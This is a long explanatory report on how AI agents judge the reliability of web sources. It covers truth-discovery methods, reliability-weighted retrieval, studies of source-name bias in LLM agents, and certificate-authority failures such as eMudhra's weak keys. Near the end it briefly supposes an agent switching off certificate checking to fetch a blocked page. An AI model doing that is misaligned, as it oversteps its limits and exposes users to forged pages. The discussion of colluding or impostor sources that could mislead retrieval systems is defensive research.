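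*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from an accurate source is hard to detect because it leaves few shared mistakes. In the heater example, four bloggers may have copied a careful newspaper for years, and the agent couldn't tell from their records until the newspaper got a recall wrong. The survey adds that copying can be indirect, and that several sites may draw on another that the agent never sees. Detecting copying also takes a lot of computation, because the method compares sources in pairs. The Google team left copying out of its model and thought that detecting it among billions of pages needed more work.

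Deliberate copiers can also disguise themselves. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated liars who tried to overturn a single fact against 25 other sources. If the liars copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. If they copied only half their answers and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of what it published. An attacker who builds up a good record to pass off one lie therefore needs few sources, but overturning five facts in the same way took over 700 liars.

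### Does agreement point to the truth?

Philosophers have studied the same problem for witnesses instead of web pages. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several people independently tell the same story, it can become highly probable even if none of them is very reliable. For example, if a story starts at even odds, the combination rule makes it 98% likely once ten independent witnesses who are each right 60% of the time agree on it.

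But each witness has to be at least slightly more reliable than a coin toss, since agreement among even a thousand coin tosses wouldn't change the odds that a claim is true. Agreement can only amplify credibility the reports already have, a point Erik Olsson uses in *Against Coherence* (2005) against the coherentists' answer to the regress.

Olsson also proved the more general result that no measure of how well a set of reports fits together can guarantee that a better fit makes the set more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this too in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). I think an agent should take this result seriously, because a single author can write five pages that fit together perfectly. A good fit counts as evidence only after the agent has some reason to think that the pages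 are independent and more reliable than chance.

### Reliability scores in RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, a RAG system built on these ideas. Ordinary RAG pools documents from all sources and retrieves the most relevant, so a source that publishes many well-targeted pages can crowd out the rest. RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and asks the model to answer from one source at a time.

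The system first estimates each source's reliability with a set of test questions. For each question, it gets an answer from every source, replaces any answer that the source's documents don't support with "I don't know", and groups answers that mean the same thing. The group with the most weight wins. A source's reliability *w* is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer. Its new weight is *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and the process repeats. With nine sources, one that matches the winning answer 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1, and one that matches it one time in nine has a weight of 0. To answer a user's question, the system asks the sources in order, starting with the most reliable, until four have given relevant answers, and then takes a weighted vote.

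For the main tests, Hwang and colleagues took 1,600 questions from each of three standard question sets. They used 200 to estimate reliabilities and 1,400 to test the results. A model paraphrased Wikipedia passages to make true documents, and it wrote false documents for nine different wrong answers to each question. Every source had documents for about 60% of the questions. In the hardest test, each of the nine sources told the truth either 90% or 10% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for one question set, with the model Llama 3 8B:

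| Unreliable sources, out of nine | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| One vote per source | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

Without documents, the model answered 25.3% of questions correctly. RA-RAG was no more accurate than a simple vote when only one source was unreliable, but it was 23 points better when seven were. It also did about as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities. RA-RAG's accuracy still fell as unreliable sources replaced reliable ones, mostly because there were fewer good documents to find. With 1,000 sources, the limit of four sources cut the text processed per question by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

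Two reliable sources could beat seven unreliable ones without outside help because each unreliable source picked its wrong answers at random from the nine available. When two reliable sources both had documents, they agreed about 81% of the time, while two unreliable ones agreed only 10% of the time. If the seven had all given the same wrong answers, they would have agreed about 82% of the time, and the loop would have rated them as the reliable ones. The test therefore shows that RA-RAG can cope with a majority of careless sources, but it doesn't cover a majority that copy one another or collude.

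Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were close to the share of claims that human fact-checkers had found true: 17.5% against 16.5% for one politician, 53.9% against 60.6% for the other, and 66.0% against 73.8% for the news account. Some of this success may come from the fact-checkers' own work, since a Google News search for a politician's claim could easily return a published verdict on it. The news account is a better test of how the method handles new claims. The method classified 79.5% of the account's posts correctly, but calling every post true would have scored 73.8%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when few other sources cover a topic, and that a reliable account can suddenly start publishing falsehoods if someone hacks it.

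Later systems change parts of this design. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates the scores after every question, so a hacked account should lose its standing sooner. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) repeatedly samples a small group of documents, favoring reliable ones, and combines the answers it gets from each group, but it needs the reliability weights as an input. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score chosen in advance, so it also depends on whoever chose the scores.

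*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system for grading claims that borrows from Islamic scholars of hadith, who judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it down. The system raises a claim's grade only if another chain supports the claim and shares no narrator, AI model family or upstream source with the first. It correctly did not raise the grade in eight control cases, including some where the chains shared a source or a model family. But it can check only recorded connections, so it would miss undeclared copying.

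### When the loop settles on the wrong answer

In the eight-heater example, the loop rated the regulator as always right. Reversing every answer and replacing each source's reliability *r* with 1 − *r* gives a second explanation, in which the regulator is always wrong. The reports are equally probable under both explanations, so they can't be used to choose between them. The loop reached the first only because every source started at 80%. If every source had started at 20%, it would have reached the second.

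The fourth view therefore does have a trust anchor, the assumption that sources are right more often than wrong. This assumption is reasonable for most questions, and much weaker than trusting a particular regulator. It fails where most sources repeat the same misconception or where a single party has published most of the pages. More rounds won't help, because each round makes the majority look more reliable and its answer more certain.

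When sources disagree, checking them against an outside reference can help decide which to trust. Dong and colleagues at Google gave each source a starting score based on how many of its facts matched Freebase, a public database. This roughly halved the model's average squared error, from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so the measured gain is probably too large, though some improvement is still likely.

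Testing judges on claims known to be false can also show how far to trust their agreement. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives a panel of AI judges deliberately corrupted claims and counts how often all the judges accept the same one. If three judges each accept a fifth of the false claims and err independently, all three should accept the same false claim less than 1 time in 100. If that happens 1 time in 10, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems, and the system sends the panel's claims to be checked against evidence.

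The same test would work for the shopper's newspaper and blogs. The agent could collect older recall stories that manufacturers later confirmed or denied, and count how often all five sources were wrong together. The manufacturers would be a trust anchor only for those few dozen settled cases. The agent could then use the scores on recalls that no manufacturer has commented on yet.

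## Trust by the model's own judgement

An agent can score a source only if it has several of that source's past reports, and many pages come from sources with hardly any. The fifth view is that this shortage doesn't matter much, because a capable model can read each page as a careful person would and judge how far to believe it.

A model can judge sites that no list will ever cover. If a retired electrician writes about the wiring of 1970s heaters, the model can check whether he names the parts correctly and admits what he doesn't know. It can read a German safety notice about a heater that the manufacturer also sells in Britain. It can also judge each claim on a page separately, believing a manufacturer about a model number while doubting its claims about the heater's safety.

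The other views also depend on judgement. NewsGuard's journalists use it to apply their criteria, and TrustRank relied on it for the choice of seeds. Somebody also has to decide whether a newspaper's good record on politics tells us anything about heaters. If judgement is needed anyway, there is a good argument for using it last, when the agent has both the question and the pages.

### Leaving the page

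A careful reader can also check a claim elsewhere before believing it. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes lateral reading as professional fact-checkers' strategy of searching beyond the page. Someone who stays on a blog sees only what the blogger put there, such as a neat design, a calm tone and a reassuring "About" page. A lateral reader opens new tabs to find out who runs the blog, what others say about it, and whether anyone closer to the facts reports the same thing. Those other pages need judging too, but the blogger has much less control over them.

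Several systems imitate this habit. ReadProbe, which Zhang built with Ronak Pradeep in 2023, generates questions a careful reader might ask, searches the web, and writes answers that cite their sources. A later system splits the work among several AI agents. One writes search queries, another retrieves passages, and a third checks whether there is enough information. Others write the questions and a report for the reader.

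Zhang and two colleagues organised two rounds of public tests of such systems at TREC, an evaluation programme for search technology. In 2024, the systems had to write questions about news articles and find documents that would help answer them. They were fairly good at finding documents, but even leading models struggled to ask the right questions. Their questions were less varied than those of human experts and overlapped little with them. In 2025, experts researched each article on the open web, then listed the questions that mattered and weighted them by importance. The strongest system covered only about a third of the weighted questions on average.

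The result suggests that giving an agent a better search engine won't be enough, because an agent that never asks whether the reporter confused two similar heaters is unlikely to find out. However, a system may have asked good questions that the experts didn't think of, and newer models may do better.

### What developers ask for

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic contrasts "clear rules and decision procedures" with "cultivating good judgment" and acknowledges that rules are more transparent in advance. When it announced the document, Anthropic said it wanted Claude to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity" when making real decisions. The same trade-off applies to trusting sources. Anyone can read an allow-list before the agent runs, but the constitution's instruction to be sceptical of unreliable websites requires Claude to work out which websites those are.

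OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives web pages and other tool outputs "No Authority" by default, but this concerns whether to obey their instructions, not whether to believe their claims. The October 2025 version recommends that assistants try to avoid factual errors, express uncertainty, and give users what they need to make their own decisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". For example, a shopper may ask how to get a refund for a recalled heater when there was no recall.

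These documents describe the developers' aims. OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its document that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, so finding out what models actually respond to requires experiments.

### The name on the story

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour certain sources even when the content is the same. It used twelve mostly small models from six providers, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the direct test, a model saw the names of two news outlets, journals or shops and ranked them. In the indirect test for news, it read two AI-written versions of the same story, each with an outlet's name attached, and picked the one it would rather publish. The researchers tried every pairing of outlets and controlled for the order of the stories.

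An outlet's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. If names made no difference, every outlet in one set of 60 would score about 50%. If a model followed a fixed ranking of outlets and ignored the stories, the scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores had a standard deviation of 29.0 points in the direct test and 18.1 in the indirect test, where it chose between equivalent stories. The indirect result is about 60% of the largest possible spread. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had much weaker preferences, and larger models generally had stronger ones.

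Some of these preferences are sensible. When the models picked papers for a seminar, they chose those labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision. This is closer to rating a source separately for each kind of question than NewsGuard's single score per site is.

Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was given the service's name, but in only 53% when it was given the service's X handle. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age when it was given as a founding year rather than a number of years. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit the way models recognise names.

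The researchers then tested the models on real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from the left, centre and right. For each event, a model judged which of three articles had the best journalistic standards. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped them, so a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still choose an article with a right-leaning perspective if it carried one of those outlets' names.

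The models may have been right to use the names. A reader often can't tell from the text whether a quotation is accurate, and the outlet's record is then good evidence. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. But a developer will find it hard to make the model disregard names. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about the outlets and consider only the article's quality had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

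Prompts did work when they told a model what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller in 70% of cases when told to focus on price, up from 48%. Telling an agent to check the date and the model number may therefore help more than telling it to be unbiased.

### When the worse item wins

Khan and colleagues gave the models articles to read, but *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that ran their own searches. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, with up to ten results per search. Another model, which couldn't see where an item came from, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers also rotated every list so that each item appeared once in each position.

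Every agent favoured some sites over others, even when the items on both met the same requirements. All twelve favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

The researchers then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two. The figures are medians across agents and types of request.

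| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | Worse item wins |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

"Worse" here means only that an item matched the request's requirements less well, as judged from its title and a short extract. A shopper might reasonably accept a slightly worse match from a shop with an easy returns policy. Favoured sites also tended to have items that met more of the requirements, so the agents' preferences had some basis.

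But site names influenced the agents' choices even when the items stayed the same. Song and colleagues took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a site the agents favoured and one from a site they avoided, and swapped the site names. Agents chose an item more often when it carried the favoured name, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

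Missing information seems to make the problem worse. If a request specified a price and the page didn't give one, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it usually had low prices. The researchers tested remedies on five models, which initially chose the favoured shop's product between 69% and 96% of the time.

| Change | Effect on choosing the favoured shop, in percentage points |
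|---|---|
| Add the same price to both products | 3 to 28 lower |
| Tell the model that the shop has no bearing on the price | Between 1 lower and 1 higher |
| Tell the model that the other shop is usually cheap | 7 to 23 lower |

The third remedy replaces one preconception with another that may be false, and a developer can use it only after finding out which shop the model avoids. Adding the missing fact is better where the agent can find it, though all five models still chose the favoured shop at least 59% of the time when the prices were equal.

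These results show that an agent can have the relevant facts in front of it and still give a site's name too much weight. The agents were choosing what to buy, book or read, and nobody asked them whether a claim was true, so the results don't show how often a site's name leads an agent to believe something false.

### Grading the pages that models cite

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to twelve systems and collected 3,996 sources. A model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, the author's accountability, the site owner's accountability, the domain's authority and the layout's clarity. In the overall score, each content criterion counts one and a half times as much as each of the others.

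| System | Overall, out of 100 | Relevance, out of 5 | Factual accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.51 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.24 | 4.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.21 | 4.22 |
| Exa | 80.1 | 3.65 | 4.12 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.63 | 4.10 |
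| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.52 | 4.00 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.07 |

GPT-5 led on six of the eight criteria, but its pages were slightly less relevant than the top five results of an ordinary Google search. Apart from GPT-5 and Grok, the systems were within four points of each other, and newer models have since replaced several of them. Good sources also didn't guarantee good answers. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the reference answer only 5% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine systems tested, although its sources ranked fourth overall. (The test required an exact match, which probably explains why even GPT-5 managed only 18%.)

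Jin and colleagues also tested whether a better search tool could make up for a weaker model. They gave the search tools Gensee and Tavily to two versions of DeepSeek, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

| | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

They conclude that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. The evidence that it outperforms reasoning is a lead of 0.2 points, which a plain average of the same eight criteria reverses, with 4.28 for reasoning plus Tavily and 4.26 for no reasoning plus Gensee. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee. The safer conclusion is that the model without reasoning found much better sources with Gensee than with Tavily, and that reasoning made up for most of the difference with Tavily.

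All of these scores depend on the model that did the grading. Jin and colleagues compared its scores with those of two graduate students on 45 pages. Its average error was 0.37 points for factual accuracy, 0.41 for the authority of the domain and 0.91 for freshness. The freshness error is large on a five-point scale, and freshness matters a great deal for a recall. The researchers had also used those 45 pages to tune the grader, so it would probably agree less closely with people on new pages.

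Models may be better at more concrete judgements. In Song and colleagues' study, the model that judged whether items met users' requirements agreed with human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with one another.

Yang and Menczer (2025) asked models to rate the credibility of whole news sources rather than single pages. But even a model whose ratings matched the experts' perfectly might not use them when choosing between pages. Khan and colleagues compared the rankings from their direct and indirect tests and found that the match varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when choosing between stories. A developer who wants to know which news sites an agent trusts should therefore test it on realistic searches as well as ask it for ratings.

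### Where the judgement comes from

The regress comes back in the model's training. If a model trusts the newspaper because of what it learned in training, the agent is relying on whoever wrote the training data, whoever selected it, and whoever decided which answers to reward.

Song and colleagues showed how easily training can create a preference. They invented pairs of shops with names such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer always picked the product that better met the request. When the first shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time in training, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When its name was on the better product only 20% of the time in training, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time in the same test.

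The preferred answers depended only on the products, so a model can learn to favour a shop without anyone rewarding it for doing so. Somebody approved each entry in a browser's root store and can remove it, but no one can inspect a similar list of trusted newspapers inside a model. Khan and colleagues tested one possible origin of the models' rankings of news outlets by counting how often each outlet's name appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of web text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

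Asking a second model is only a partial remedy. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly, possibly because their training data included much of the same web text. If so, agreement between two models about a newspaper is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

Supporters of the fifth view can reply that judgement deserves some trust if it passes tests, wherever it came from. A developer could show the agent a few hundred old recall stories whose outcomes are known, with the pages as they stood on the day, and ask how likely each recall was to be real. The agent would pass if about 70% of the recalls it rated at 70% turned out to be real, and its other ratings were similarly accurate. The developer could also swap the names of the sources to see how much the names affected the answers.

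Training can then correct some of the mistakes. Song and colleagues' three models initially chose Amazon over other shops 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After further training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. For newspapers, the training examples should instead reflect how often each one was right, since some are more accurate than others.

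This is a good reply, but it makes whoever recorded the outcomes the trust anchor, and the agent may do worse on kinds of questions for which nobody has recorded outcomes. The test cases also have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model may remember the outcomes. Khan and colleagues published their tool for collecting AllSides articles partly so that others can test models on new ones. Developers would need to repeat the tests for every new model, because two models built from the same base can have quite different preferences.

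### Reading the six pages

In the heater case, an agent with good judgement would first look for the date on the regulator's page. Without checking it, an agent might rely on the regulator's reputation and assume that the official list is complete. It would then read the newspaper's story to find out how the reporter knew about the recall, and compare the blogs' details with the newspaper's to see whether the blogs had copied the story.

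Next it would leave those pages. It would search for the exact model number, the manufacturer's own notice, and any recall of the same heater in another country or under another brand name. Suppose it finds that the manufacturer recalled a different heater last year, and that the two model numbers differ by one digit. The reporter may have confused them. The earlier estimate of a 58% chance of a recall assumed that the newspaper invents a recall for 1 in 100 sound heaters. If it does so for 1 in 10 sound heaters that have a recalled near-namesake, the odds become

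$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.25}{1} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.14$$

which is a probability of 12%. (The new figure is invented, like the others.) The newspaper's overall record is the same as before, and no list of reliable sources would have told the agent to look for a similar model number.

An agent with worse judgement could read the same pages and side with the most familiar name, or with whichever page came first in the results, as most models did in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The shopper would have trouble telling the two agents apart, because both could write a confident answer with links. The agent should therefore report what it checked. It could say that the regulator's list is nine days old, that the newspaper article doesn't name its source, and that the manufacturer recalled a heater with a nearly identical number last year. The shopper can then compare the number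 in the article with the one on the heater's label.

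## Can appointed authorities be policed?

Even an agent that relies on its own judgement needs certificates to know whose page it is reading. The case for appointing authorities was that other people can notice when one fails and remove it from the list. Certificate authorities, which issue these certificates, are the best test of that claim, because their failures have been public for at least 15 years and browser makers have published their reasons for removing authorities.

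### DigiNotar and the Gmail users

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into its network and used its systems to sign false certificates, including one on 10 July that covered google.com and all its subdomains. The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 false certificates.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found. It missed the one for Google, and it didn't tell browser makers or the public. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran, which would have exposed their email and passwords. Fox-IT traced the certificate's use to about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian.

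In late August, an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

Several institutions had vouched for DigiNotar. Auditors had certified it, browser makers had put it in their root stores, and the Dutch government used it for its own websites. Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the government's root, because the government believed they were safe. It stopped trusting them a few days later, when the government changed its mind.

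None of the parties doing the vouching caught the false certificate. Google caught it because it had stated in advance who could vouch for its sites, but few other sites had that protection. Certificate Transparency, which followed, was meant to let every site owner find false certificates.

### Removed for their conduct

A CA can also lose browsers' trust without anyone forging a certificate. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest CAs. Google said that over several years Entrust had broken rules, failed to keep its promises to improve and made too little progress. That spring, for example, Entrust learned that thousands of its certificates lacked a required piece of information, but it kept issuing more of them and revoked them late. The missing information was harmless in itself, but a CA that is slow to revoke certificates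 over a small fault may also be slow in an emergency.

In May 2025, Google gave similar reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and NetLock, a Hungarian CA. Auditors and several root stores had vouched for all three companies. Much of the evidence against them came from their own public incident reports, where browser makers and volunteers could compare each promise with what happened next.

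Google phased in these removals. Chrome went on accepting certificates that CT logs had timestamped before a cut-off date and rejected later ones, which gave websites time to find another CA before their old certificates expired. The timestamp comes from the log, so a CA can't get around the cut-off by backdating a certificate. A phased removal works for a careless CA, but it would be far too slow for one like DigiNotar, whose keys an attacker could use.

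Some of the trust in Entrust moved to Sectigo, a large CA. According to Entrust's *Certificate Solutions Repository*, its roots passed to Sectigo in September 2025. Sectigo's *Announcement* describes a plan to move the keys legally and physically, and to help the remaining customers switch. Sectigo thought many, perhaps all, of the systems still depending on Entrust's certificates shouldn't have needed publicly trusted certificates. By then, Sectigo was also vouching for eMudhra.

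### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority run by Fina, a Croatian state-owned financial agency, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's authorisation. That is the internet address of a Cloudflare service that tells browsers and apps where to find websites. Someone who held the private keys and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service and sent people to the wrong servers. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests, and nobody has found evidence of misuse.

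All twelve certificates were in public CT logs, but they attracted no attention until September 2025, when someone raised them on a Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare sells security services and offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but it admitted that its own monitoring didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also admitted that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because there were too many to review. A regulator with a small web team may miss such certificates too.

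Whether a certificate authority is trusted depends on which list of authorities the software uses. Microsoft had put Fina in its root store, while Google, Mozilla and Apple had not. The certificates threatened people who used Microsoft's browser or other Windows software, but not people who used Chrome, Firefox or Safari.

### A private key equal to 4

eMudhra is a digital identity company in Bengaluru. MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, recounts how it applied to Mozilla in 2018 and cited its work for India's tax authorities and army. It became one of roughly a hundred organisations whose signatures every major browser accepts.

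In April 2025, eMudhra created keys for eight new intermediate CAs, six for websites and two for signing software. The keys were for an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Everyone starts from the same public point *G*. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* reached by adding *G* to itself until there are *d* copies:

$$Q = dG = \underbrace{G + G + \cdots + G}_{d \text{ copies}}$$

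A computer can quickly calculate the public key *Q* from the private key *d*, but calculating *d* from *Q* is impractical if someone picked *d* at random from roughly 10<sup>115</sup> possible values. eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone could find one by taking the public key from its certificate and trying *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on until one matched. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates passed every structural check because even a small multiple of *G*, such as 4*G*, is a valid point on the curve.

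eMudhra's explanation, as shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, summarises it, is that staff had modified their usual procedure to test moving keys between data centres. A bug in the test created a second, weak set of keys with almost the same names as the proper ones, and the weak set ended up in the certificates.

Sectigo made the mistake more dangerous by cross-signing all eight intermediates in May 2025. An established CA cross-signs a newer CA's key so that programs trusting only the established CA will also accept the newer one. A forged certificate could therefore lead back to either eMudhra's root or Sectigo's. Deleting eMudhra's root wouldn't protect a program that still trusted Sectigo's and never checked for revocations.

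An ordinary CA certificate passes on nearly all of its issuer's trust, whereas a link in TrustRank passes on only part of a site's trust. Someone who worked out that a key was 4 could have signed a certificate for a bank, a newspaper or the heater regulator, even if none of them had heard of eMudhra.

### From the report to the exit

On Saturday 17 October 2026, someone calling himself Wayne reported the keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys. Browser makers could verify that he had the keys by checking the signatures against the public certificates, without relying on his word.

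The browser makers reacted quickly. Jackson records in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google also blocked them that evening. *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Google blocked the keys themselves, which covered every certificate that used them, and that users didn't need to update or restart Chrome. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

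On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that the chairman said the business made up 1% of revenue, complained about the cost of compliance, and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. The chairman also said that eMudhra had revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery and that nobody had suffered a breach. India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fearmongering, but India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers with the keys could impersonate websites and steal credentials.

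Browser makers wanted to know whether eMudhra's other keys were safe. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) notes that the company had still not filed a formal incident report on Mozilla's ticket by 1 November. It had appointed KPMG as an outside reviewer two days earlier, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Google judged that eMudhra's answers had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys, and announced a cut-off date for new certificates under eMudhra's one remaining root in Chrome (Chrome Root Program, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, 2026). In effect, the burden of proof was on eMudhra to show that its other keys were sound.

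The removal also hurt websites that had done nothing wrong. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government sites would no longer load. An agent that needed one of those sites would have lost its best source. It might then have answered from blogs, or switched off certificate checking to get the page if it could write its own commands. Switching off the check would be much worse, because the agent would then accept a forged page from anyone who could intercept its connection.

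### What the audits and earlier incidents missed

According to eMudhra, two independent audits failed to detect the weak keys. An audit of a CA mainly tests whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of its procedure for creating keys, and a company can pass an audit by following a flawed procedure exactly. Comparing each new public key with the first 255 multiples of *G* would have caught the mistake immediately, without access to any secret.

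In November 2025, Theo Buehler proposed adding this test to badkeys, a free tool that looks for insecure public keys. Hanno (2026), the tool's developer, recounts in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that he had already written a script that generated keys for private values up to 16, and that he regularly scanned a public database containing every intermediate certificate in use. Adding the script's keys to his blocklist would have exposed the key whose private value was 4. Instead, he looked for a more elegant method that would cover larger values, found it complicated to build, and spent the following months mostly on other weaknesses. He was under no obligation to run the test, but browser makers and auditors had the same certificates, and checking them was part of their job.

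Better tests of keys would not help if the underlying mathematics failed. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It does not name any algorithm.

eMudhra had also been in trouble before, and one earlier incident involved six of the same eight keys. Anyone can check a CA's signed list of revoked certificates with the public key in the CA's own certificate. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) records that in late May 2025 eMudhra published lists for the six new website intermediates, and that none of the signatures matched. Sectigo noticed and sent an email on 3 June, which eMudhra's filters quarantined. eMudhra saw a second email on 5 June and published corrected lists the next morning.

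A mismatch like this can mean that the CA signed the list with the wrong key or put the wrong key in the certificate. eMudhra reported that it had signed with the wrong key, and Mozilla's ticket closed in July, marked as fixed. In fact, the certificates contained the wrong keys. According to eMudhra's later account, it had signed the original lists with the strong keys, which didn't match the weak keys in the certificates. It then signed the lists again with the weak keys, and the error disappeared.

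eMudhra promised to automate the process and to check every signature against the certificate before publishing a list. A weak key passes that check, since it is the correct partner of the public key in the certificate. The reviewers accepted a remedy that stopped the alarm without anyone establishing why a second set of keys existed.

Two other Mozilla Bugzilla tickets cover problems that Google found at eMudhra. In one, eMudhra had reissued certificates using keys it should have known were compromised, and Google had to point this out. In the other, eMudhra had taken 74 days in 2024 to disclose new intermediates and cross-signatures that Google's rules required it to disclose within seven. Google found that delay in November 2025 while evaluating one of eMudhra's roots, but its review didn't find a private key that anyone could work out by counting, although the weak keys were seven months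 old by then.

The pattern is easy to see afterwards, and many CAs have tickets about late disclosures. The mismatched signatures, however, were direct evidence that something was wrong with these particular keys.

### Browsers and everything else

Anyone could have forged a certificate during those 18 months, but browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency, such as Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari, protected their users even though nobody knew about the weakness. These browsers would have rejected a forged certificate that wasn't logged, and logging it would have left a permanent trace. The logs contain no website certificates from the weak intermediates before the discovery, so evidently nobody used this attack against users of these browsers.

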